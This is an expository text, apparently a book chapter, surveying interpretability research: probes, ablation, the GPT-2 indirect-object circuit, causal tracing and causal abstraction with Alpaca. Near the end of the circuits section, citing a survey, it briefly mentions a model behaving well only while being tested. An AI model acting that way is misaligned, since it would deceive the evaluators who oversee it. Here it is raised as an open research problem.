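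Readable models do not automatically help people find mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some participants saw how the model calculated its price, and others saw only the result. Those who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its output. But participants who saw the model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Unlike the doctors who could recognise the asthma rule as dangerous, these participants lacked expert knowledge and time to study the model.

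The wording of an explanation also matters. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions in familiar and unfamiliar domains*, Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne (2023) compared counterfactual explanations, such as "if you had asked for a lower amount, your application would have been approved", with causal ones, such as "because you asked for a high amount, your application was not approved". Across four experiments, 731 people saw an AI system's decisions about whether someone was fit to drive after drinking, or about the safety of chemicals. Participants rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful, but predicted the system's decisions no better with them than with the causal ones. When participants had to make the decisions themselves, counterfactual explanations improved their accuracy more than causal ones did. Which kind of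 explanation appears to work better therefore depends on whether a study measures ratings, predictions or decisions.

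## A circuit in GPT-2: from reading internal states to changing them

Changing one fact in a CV shows how much that fact affects a language model's output, but not how the network gets from the text to the output. A mechanistic explanation has to describe those internal steps. Researchers who have a network's weights can read every number it computes, but they still have to work out which numbers matter and what they represent.

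Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Two kinds of component, attention heads and MLPs, update these lists layer by layer. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a weight for every earlier token and copies information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. A head "attends to" a token if it gives that token a large weight. MLPs process each token's list separately. Both kinds of component add their results to the list, where later layers can use them. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The internal numbers that a particular input produces are called activations.

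### Reading a board position

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) applied probes, the classifiers that read a network's activations, to a small transformer they had trained on Othello. In this game, two players place black and white discs on a board and flip the discs they trap. The model, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves such as "E3", never a board. After it had been trained on 20 million random games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. The error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues left out every training game that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, so the model had not simply memorised games.

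They then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use a weighted sum of the activations, misclassified at least 20% of the squares. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, misclassified as few as 1.7%. Nonlinear probes on an untrained copy of the model misclassified about 25% or more, so training had evidently made the board much easier to recover.

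A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information, so Li and colleagues tested this by editing the activations. They picked a square, say one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because those layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the old board. Othello-GPT then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one.

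*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a nonlinear probe may compute the board itself instead of finding it in the model. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) removes much of this doubt. It reports that a linear probe can find the board if its labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". The players alternate, so a black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, and a linear probe for "black" has no constant pattern to find. With the new labels, adding a simple vector to the activations was enough to control the predicted moves.

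### Removing what a probe finds

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased information from a model to test whether the model uses it. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from the surrounding text. They applied INLP, the erasing procedure also used in the restaurant-review benchmark, to remove information about a grammatical property, then measured how well BERT still predicted words.

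Any large change to the activations may do damage, whatever information it removes, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of directions at random as a control. The table shows percentages. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Accuracy of the probe | Accuracy of always guessing the most common value | Word prediction after erasing the property | Word prediction after removing random directions |
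|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The probe could find where phrases start, but erasing that information did not make the model worse at predicting words. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy had no detectable correlation with how much the property mattered for predicting words. In the row for grammatical relations, removing the same number of random directions did almost as much damage as erasing the property, which is why the control matters.

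BERT could see the words it had to predict in this test, which explains the 94%. With the words hidden, as in BERT's training, its accuracy started at 57.7%, and erasing information about where phrases start lowered it by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for erasing random directions. So BERT may make slight use of phrase starts after all. The test also covers only the layer where the information is erased, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may already have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer.

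### Mary or John

Erasing a property can show that a model uses it, but not which components do so or how. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to explain one behaviour of a language model from start to finish. They chose GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and gave it unfinished sentences like this one:

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

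The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. One way to find it is to list the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues set out to show that GPT-2 does something like this and to identify which attention heads do it.

They measured success by the logit difference, the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, it averaged 3.56, a difference that makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". GPT-2 scored the right name higher in 99.3% of the sentences, but gave it an average probability of only 49%, because other words can also follow "to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task, probably because it requires the right name to score higher than every other word. The logit difference therefore measures how GPT-2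 chooses between two names, but not how it comes to output a name at all.

### Ablation and patching

To test whether a head matters, researchers can ablate it by replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the task. In intervention notation, they run the model under do(a = ã), where a is the head's output and ã the replacement. Setting ã to zero is simplest, but later components may depend on the head's usual output, which may be far from zero. Wang and colleagues instead used the head's average output on sentences from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The average keeps what these sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next, and removes the information about which name occurs twice.

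Activation patching uses the head's output from one particular other run instead of an average. Both techniques measure a head's total effect, which includes everything it changes in later heads. Causal mediation analysis separates the part of an effect that passes through a given intermediate variable from the part that does not, and Jesse Vig and colleagues had applied it to gender bias in language models in 2020. Wang and colleagues extended the idea with path patching, which measures the effect of one head, the sender, on one later component, the receiver:

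1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save all the activations.
2. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output taken from the other version. Freeze every other head at its original output, and let the MLPs recompute theirs.
3. Record the value that the receiver gets in this run.
4. Run the original sentence a last time, with only the receiver's value replaced by the recorded one, and measure the logit difference.

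Freezing the other heads stops the change from reaching the receiver through them. Halpern's definition of an actual cause likewise holds a set of variables W at their actual values, and freezing proved necessary here too.

### Tracing the circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues started from the output and looked for the heads that affect it directly. Three heads in the last few layers strongly favoured "Mary". These heads attended to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59, and seemed to copy whatever name they attended to. The researchers tested this by calculating what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three heads name movers.

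The researchers next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Using path patching, they identified four earlier heads, the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject). Patching these heads made the name movers attend more to "John". The researchers then looked for the heads that supply the S-inhibition heads, and continued in this way towards the input. The resulting circuit, the part of the network responsible for the behaviour, contains 26 of the model's 144 heads.

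| Group | Heads | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | the word after the first "John" | record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | the second "John" | attend to the first "John" and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | the second "John" | produce the same signal by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | the final "to" | pass the signal on, which turns the name movers away from "John" |
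| Name movers | 3 | the final "to" | attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | the final "to" | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | the final "to" | copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

Nobody knows why GPT-2 has heads that make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the model less confident, which reduces the penalty for mistakes during training.

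Establishing what the S-inhibition heads represent is harder than establishing that they matter. They could be signalling "avoid the name John" or "avoid the second name in the sentence". To find out which, the researchers took the four heads' outputs from a sentence with the first two names swapped ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to") and patched them into the run on the original. The swap kept the repeated name but moved its first occurrence from second place to first. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now rated "John" more likely than "Mary". When the patched outputs came from a sentence with unrelated names in the original pattern, the difference fell only to 2.45. The heads therefore carry both signals, and the position matters more than the name.

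### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three tests for the finished circuit. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the whole model, and F(C) the average when every head outside the circuit C is ablated.

- **Faithfulness** requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The circuit fell short by 0.46 out of 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance.
- **Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same heads K are removed from both, so that |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every K within the circuit.
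- **Minimality** requires every head to make a difference to the circuit's performance, at least after the removal of some others.

The completeness criterion is meant to detect redundancy. A network might contain two separate circuits that are each enough for the task, just as either of two starfish was enough for the label "starfish". One circuit alone would then be faithful but incomplete, because it would leave out the other.

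GPT-2 has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. Someone who saw only that result would wrongly conclude that the name movers hardly matter. It isn't known why the backups exist. One possible cause is dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so favors redundancy.

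The circuit passed the completeness test when the researchers chose K at random or removed a whole group. But when they searched for the worst K, they found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, almost the entire logit difference. They could not interpret most of these sets, so the circuit is missing something. In the minimality test, every head contributed at least 1% of the original logit difference for some choice of K.

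A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backups and the negative name movers, fell short of the model by 0.1, which made it more faithful than the full circuit. But it did worse on the completeness tests that used random sets of heads and whole groups of heads. High faithfulness is therefore weak evidence that a circuit includes everything the model uses.

The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If GPT-2 finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was inserted in the middle, GPT-2 ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit. They also did not study the MLPs, although GPT-2 could not do the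 task after they removed all the MLPs beyond the first layer.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured the same circuit's faithfulness in other reasonable ways and got very different results. Wang and colleagues had described which heads pass information to which, but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated the individual connections outside the circuit, the median score rose well above 100%, which means the circuit preferred "Mary" more strongly than the whole model did. The score fell when they patched in values from single sentences instead of averages, and also when they ablated heads at every word instead of only where they are inactive in the circuit.

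Scores also varied widely between sentences. They were higher when the giver's name came first ("When John and Mary…"), and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not for many individual sentences. A mechanism that holds on average may therefore not be the one that produced a particular decision.

Part of the variation arises because different ablations remove different information. Zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit has to include whatever supplies it. Averaging over sentences with other names leaves that information in place, so the circuit only has to determine which name is right. Miller and colleagues showed the same effect in tiny transformers built from known programs, where one connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Those positions are the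 same for every input, so patching the connection changes nothing, while setting it to zero breaks the program. Three automatic search methods had seemed unable to recover the correct circuit in these models, but all three recovered it perfectly once the "correct" circuit was defined by the kind of ablation they used.

A circuit, like a set of pixels found by ReX, is therefore an explanation that depends on the replacement the researchers chose. This is acceptable if they state the replacement, but a figure such as 87% means little without that information.

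### Finding a fact and changing it

If researchers know where a network stores a fact, that should presumably be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption with a method called causal tracing, which works as follows:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the probability of "Seattle". In one example it was 0.923.
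2. Add random noise to the words "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activations for one token in a few neighbouring layers.
4. Subtract the noisy run's probability from the new one. A large difference means that the restored activations carry the fact.

This reverses activation patching by putting information back instead of taking it out. Its averaged results had led other researchers to edit facts in the early and middle layers with a method called ROME. ROME changes the weights of one MLP so that the model outputs, for example, that a university in Madrid is in Sweden.

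Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing for 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to test whether edits work best in the layers where tracing locates the fact. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

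ROME worked very well in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation in its success for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

They suggest that a transformer builds up information over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, tracing correctly shows where the fact passes through the network, while editing shows where a change can override it. Both are causal claims, but about different interventions, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited component normally produces the behaviour. The experiments covered only simple facts and two fairly small models, so tracing may be a better guide to where to edit other kinds of knowledge.

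### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even when researchers agree on the test, several explanations may pass it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match.

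They tested every possible circuit in this network by deleting everything outside it and checking whether what remained still computed XOR. Of these circuits, 85 did so perfectly. For each of the 85, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. There were 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.

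One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count any output above 0.25 as "on", and AND if we set the threshold at 0.75. Unless the later neurons rule out one of these interpretations, we can't tell from the activations which is right.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons whose states behave like its steps under interventions. They tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. When they increased the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but did not solve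 the problem of multiple interpretations. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

One of several replies they discuss is that a pragmatist may not need a unique explanation, as long as hers lets her predict and control the network. This seems right for someone who only wants to know what happens if a certain head is switched off, because she can switch it off and see. The reply does not help someone who claims to have found *the* algorithm behind a decision.

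Another reply is that the tests are too weak. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a candidate. They think a more promising test would require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. The completeness test for the GPT-2 circuit already does this in part, since a circuit that leaves out a working duplicate would fail it. But the test compares only outputs, so it could not be used to choose between AND and OR in the example above.

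Tiny networks may also be a special case. Méloux and colleagues accept this possibility, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears in larger networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in ordinary language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that analysts make when they look for a circuit. It tested whether the resulting circuits might be the same mechanism in different forms, and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. The problem therefore seems to persist in real models, though perhaps less severely than in the XOR network.

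### A common benchmark, and circuits in 2026

With so many ways to find and score circuits, researchers had trouble telling whether new methods were better than old ones. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a two-part benchmark that runs competing methods on the same four tasks and five language models.

In one part, each method has to find the components and connections that matter most for a task. The score combines the faithfulness of circuits of different sizes, so a method does well if even its small circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. Attribution methods and mask optimisation did best. Attribution methods use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component without running every patch separately, and mask optimisation learns which components the model does not need.

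The other part compares methods for finding where a model represents a particular variable, and tests the results by changing that variable. The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses examples to learn where the network represents a variable from a proposed algorithm. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features without being told what to look for, did no better than the raw neurons. This was disappointing for a popular technique, but the test measures only how well the features match variables the researchers chose in advance.

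*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports further improvements from an open competition based on the benchmark. Entrants found better circuits by combining several methods or filtering out components with unstable effects. Nonlinear methods made substantial gains in locating variables, but like the nonlinear Othello probes, they are flexible enough that they may do part of the computation themselves. A high faithfulness score also still depends on the benchmark's choice of ablation.

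By 2026, researchers were also drawing circuits for much larger models as attribution graphs, which trace a single output back through learned features instead of whole heads. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that mechanistic work can give a richer understanding of models and more reliable control over them. But it says it is unclear whether current methods are sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss, such as a model that behaves well only while it is being tested.

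## Price comparison in Alpaca: matching a network to an algorithm

Wang and colleagues started from GPT-2's attention heads and worked towards an algorithm for choosing a name. Researchers can also start from an algorithm, as Méloux and colleagues did with XOR, and test whether a network carries it out. They then need a criterion for when an algorithm of a few steps truly describes billions of numerical operations. The criterion in the theory of causal abstraction is that a simple causal model truly describes a complicated one if corresponding interventions on the two have corresponding results.

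Some simplifications fail this test. *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (Zhang, 2024) traces the theory to a 2017 paper by Rubenstein and colleagues, which used total cholesterol as its motivating example. Experiments seemed to show that raising total cholesterol could both raise and lower the risk of heart disease. But raising total cholesterol isn't a single intervention, because the total combines LDL and HDL, which affect the heart differently, and the result depends on which one goes up. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern later defined when one causal model is an abstraction of another.

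Let L be the detailed model and H the simple one. A map τ translates each state of L into a state of H, and a map ω translates each intervention. The two models agree exactly if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers, where Run gives the values that all the variables take. One can intervene on the detailed model and translate the result, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the simple model, and the answer is the same. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, this kind of agreement leaves open where in the detailed model each simple variable is. A stricter notion, constructive abstraction, settles that by giving each simple variable its own separate block of detailed ones.

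### Swapping a sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we suspect that it computes (a + b) + c by first working out s = a + b. Its outputs can't confirm this, because a + (b + c) and (a + c) + b give the same totals. We have to intervene on the intermediate sum, using two inputs called the base and the source:

1. Run the algorithm on the base input (1, 2, 3). It computes s = 3 and outputs 6.
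2. Run it on the source input (4, 5, 6), which gives s = 9.
3. Run the base input again with s set to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Do the same to the network. Copy the activations that supposedly hold s from the source run into the base run, and check whether the output is 12.

This is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the algorithm specifies in advance what the patched network should output.

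One success proves little. If the copied activations held b + c instead, the output would be 1 + 11, which is also 12, and a + c would give 2 + 10. A source input of (4, 6, 9) does separate the three hypotheses, because they predict 13, 16 and 15. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap. For a single variable and a set of inputs X, it is

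IIA = (1/|X|²) Σ_{b, s ∈ X} [ N(b, s) = A(b, s) ].

Here N(b, s) is the network's output for base input b with activations swapped in from source input s, and A(b, s) is the algorithm's output after the matching swap. The square bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't.

### Four ways to check a price

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a lower bound, an upper bound and a price, all under $10, and an instruction to say yes only if the price lay between the bounds. Alpaca answered 85% of the prompts correctly when the bounds were between $2.50 and $7.50 apart.

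Wu and colleagues proposed four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

- **Left boundary** works out whether the price is above the lower bound, then combines this with the upper bound to get the answer.
- **Left and right boundary** checks the two bounds separately and says yes if the price passes both checks.
- **Midpoint distance** finds the middle of the range and says yes if the price is no further from it than half the range's width.
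- **Bracket identity** stores the whole range as one item and compares the price with it.

The four algorithms always give the same answer on ordinary prompts, but their predictions can differ after a swap. Suppose the base prompt has bounds of $2 and $6 and a price of $1.50, so the answer is no, and the source prompt has bounds of $3 and $8 and a price of $5. If Alpaca stores the left-boundary check, the swap replaces "not above the lower bound" with "above the lower bound". The answer should then change to yes, because $1.50 is also below $6. If Alpaca stores the range, the swap replaces $2 to $6 with $3 to $8, and the answer should stay no. Midpoint distance also predicts no, because $1.50 is $4 away from the new midpoint of $5.50, which is more than $2, half the width of the base range.

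### Learning a rotation

To make the swap, Wu and colleagues had to know which activations to copy. Alpaca represents each token at each layer with 4,096 numbers, and a network can spread one variable across many of them.

Suppose one neuron holds p + q, another holds p − q, and we want to copy p from a source run into a base run without changing q. With p = 1 and q = 2 in the base run, the neurons hold 3 and −1. With p = 4 and q = 1 in the source run, they hold 5 and 3. Copying the first neuron gives 5 and −1, which means p = 2 and q = 3, so both variables are wrong. But if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, one new coordinate depends only on p and the other only on q. Replacing the first coordinate with its value from the source run and rotating back gives 6 and 2, which means p = 4 and q = 2, as intended.

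Distributed Alignment Search, or DAS, learns such a rotation from examples. If h_b and h_s are the activations from the base and source runs, the patched activations are

h′ = R⁻¹[ (1 − M) ∘ R h_b + M ∘ R h_s ].

The matrix R rotates the activations. The mask M contains a 1 for each rotated coordinate that comes from the source and a 0 for each that comes from the base, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. Training does not change the network's weights. For each pair of prompts, the program computes the algorithm's output after the swap and adjusts R to make the patched network more likely to produce that output. For Alpaca, R has about 16.8 million entries.

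In the original method, researchers had to choose how many coordinates to swap and run a separate search for each choice. Wu and colleagues' version, Boundless DAS, learns this number too. The entries of M start as fractions between 0 and 1, so training can adjust them gradually, and all end up practically 0 or 1. Where the method found a variable, it needed only 5% to 10% of the coordinates.

### How well the algorithms matched

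Wu and colleagues searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. The table gives the highest interchange intervention accuracy at any of these locations. The lower four rows report checks on an algorithm that had done well.

| Test | Alpaca's accuracy on the task | Highest interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.85 | 0.90 |
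| Left and right boundary | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Midpoint distance | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Bracket identity | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Left boundary, new price range | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Left and right boundary, irrelevant text before the instruction | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Left and right boundary, answers "True" and "False" | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Left and right boundary, only prompts that Alpaca gets wrong | 0 | 0.71 |

With random rotations, the left-boundary and left-and-right-boundary algorithms score about 0.50, while midpoint distance and bracket identity score about 0.60, so the latter two did only a little better than chance. The two successful algorithms are compatible, because the left-boundary algorithm doesn't specify how Alpaca handles the upper bound. The left-and-right-boundary score of 0.86 is the better evidence that Alpaca checks the bounds separately. It may be slightly lower than the left-boundary score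 only because two variables are harder to locate than one.

Accuracy was high at layer 10, a token or two after the price, then dropped over the next few tokens and rose again at the end of the prompt. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca finishes the checks soon after processing the price and later copies the results to the last token, where it produces its answer.

For the new price range, Wu and colleagues learned a rotation on prompts about $5.49 to $8.49 and used it unchanged on prompts about $2.51 to $5.51. It worked equally well, as expected if the swapped coordinates stand for "above the lower bound" and not for particular prices. The rotation also survived the addition of 20 irrelevant opening passages and the change from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False", though with the new answer words it failed near the output, where the network selects the word. On the prompts that Alpaca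 got wrong, Wu and colleagues take the score of 0.71 as a sign that it uses the same mechanism and narrowly misses. That is plausible, but random rotations already score about 0.50 on ordinary prompts, so the margin is smaller than a comparison with zero suggests.

They acknowledge two limits. Even a perfect score would identify a correct algorithm but perhaps not the only one, much as Méloux and colleagues later found with tiny networks. Researchers can also test only the algorithms they think of.

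### Other methods under the same theory

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) argues that many methods for explaining networks test hypotheses of this kind and differ mainly in the simple model they assume. LIME and other output-based methods assume the smallest model, with only an input and an output. Causal mediation analysis adds one variable between them. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2, becomes a series of interchange interventions in which later swaps use the results of earlier ones. For ablation and concept erasure, the simple model has two variables that each affect a third.

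Sparse autoencoders and DAS both describe the network's activations using new variables, but only DAS looks for the variables of a given algorithm. Faithfulness is then a matter of degree, measured by how closely the network and the algorithm agree under intervention.

The common language makes it easier to see how much a method's results can show. A good LIME score supports a model with no internal steps, so it cannot be evidence about what happens inside the network. Zhang objects that the theory mostly restates existing methods in formal terms and deals more with when two models are equivalent than with how to find a useful simplification.

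### Any network, any algorithm

A rotation is a very restricted way to redescribe activations. The theory itself allows any one-to-one map, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with this freedom any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
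- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network is big enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

The assumptions are mild for a language model that does its task well. For example, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second assumption if its calculations are exact.

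The adding network shows how the proof works. Each input produces different activations at a given layer, so the activations identify the input. An unrestricted map can convert them into new coordinates, each of which identifies the input on its own. There are enough real numbers for this because the inputs are countable and the real numbers are not. We then declare that the first coordinate stands for a + b, which is fair in the sense that a + b can be computed from the input.

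Next we replace the first coordinate for (1, 2, 3) with the one for (4, 5, 6) and keep the other coordinates. No input produces this combination, so we can choose which activations it translates back into. We choose activations from which the rest of the network outputs 12, and the third assumption guarantees that some exist. Doing this for every pair of inputs, and layer by layer for longer algorithms, gives a perfect score. For the source (4, 6, 9), we would choose activations that produce 13. But we could also choose ones that produce 16 and make it appear that the network computes b + c. The map now contains the answers to the sums, and the network only turns the chosen activations into an output.

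### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem establishes that such maps exist, but not that anyone can learn them from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, from rotations to reversible neural networks with several layers. They first used a small network that had learned, almost perfectly, to judge whether the first two of four items match each other if and only if the last two do. With rotations, the algorithm that checks each pair separately matched the early layers better than the third, which could suggest where the network does this computation. The difference between layers vanished with the more flexible maps, which also scored over 80% on networks with random weights.

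The second task was the one from the GPT-2 circuit, choosing between two names. The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The flexible maps aligned the algorithm even with the two smallest models, which never learned the task. They also matched it perfectly to untrained models of every size.

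These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network performs the task. An untrained model cannot pick the right name, so its perfect score must come largely from what the map learned. In the 410-million-parameter model, by contrast, the score for rotations rose roughly in step with the model's ability and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

One response is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. Sutter and colleagues point out that this assumes networks store information linearly, and that the assumption is sometimes false. Other researchers have found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Linear maps may miss such variables, but allowing any map lets a researcher find any variable she looks for. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to set a limit between these extremes. Wu and colleagues had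 earlier found a milder version of the problem in an untrained LLaMA, the model on which Alpaca is based. Even their rotations scored up to 69% on it, when always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. The score fell to zero in all their checks on new prompts.

### Implementing an algorithm and explaining by it

Hilary Putnam and John Searle had already raised this problem, arguing that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that a system implements a computation only if its parts have the right causal relations. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), the 2025 theorem raises the problem even when this causal requirement is met.

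They accept the result. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if one can redescribe the system's variables with a one-to-one map and then group them so that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the redescribed system. By this definition, the adding network does implement both (a + b) + c and a + (b + c). The claim still has the kind of content Woodward asks for, because the map shows how to control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they argue that a true claim of implementation need not explain much.

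In their view, such a claim is explanatory because it predicts behaviour nobody has yet observed. Suppose a child is shown two shapes and two faces, and can tell whether the pairs are alike, with both matching or both differing. If she does it by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, she should also be able to do it with arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell them apart. If she fails, the algorithm was a poor account of her ability, however well it fitted the shapes and faces. A map that has little to do with how the system works will rarely support such predictions.

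The evidence fits this account fairly well. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, its score was low, whereas Alpaca's rotation generalised to a new price range. The criterion is hard to apply strictly, though, because the flexible maps did generalise to new examples of the kind they were trained on. The theory doesn't specify how different the new cases should be, so the researcher has to decide. Geiger and colleagues also find it reassuring that the required maps were hard to learn. That is true of one algorithm for the matching task, which copies the first item and stayed near 50% with every map, but several others were easy to match.

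### Activations that the network never produces

Another objection is that, in the proof, the swapped values each come from a real input but together translate into patched activations that no input produces. What a network does in such a state may be weak evidence of how it normally works. LIME has the same weakness when it tests a model on defendants who could not exist.

Rotations do not remove the problem. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that a swap along a learned direction can change a model's output by activating a normally dormant pathway, which creates the illusion that the direction carries the variable. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied the same year that some of these illusions may come from the way the tests were run, and that an intervention is not faulty just because it uses directions that normally have no effect. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both papers. Whether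 such a case counts as an illusion depends partly on what one means by a cause. The swap correctly shows what would happen under the intervention, but a pathway that was inactive in an ordinary run cannot be part of what produced the output in that run.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a harder case, in which the model uses the pathway all the time. They imagine a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular noun and "are" after a plural one. Someone adds a neuron that records whether the noun is masculine or feminine but has no connections to anything later, so it cannot affect the output. A linear map can still make the noun's gender appear to control the verb.

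For example, suppose the added neuron holds −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the model's number direction holds −0.5 for singular and 0.5 for plural. The map defines a new coordinate along the direction halfway between these two. The base sentence is about a man, at (−1, −0.5), and the source sentence is about a woman, at (1, −0.5). Replacing the base sentence's value on the new coordinate with the source's adds 1 in both directions, giving (0, 0.5). The model now writes "are", although both nouns were singular. The number direction holds its usual value for a plural noun, so the later layers receive nothing unusual.

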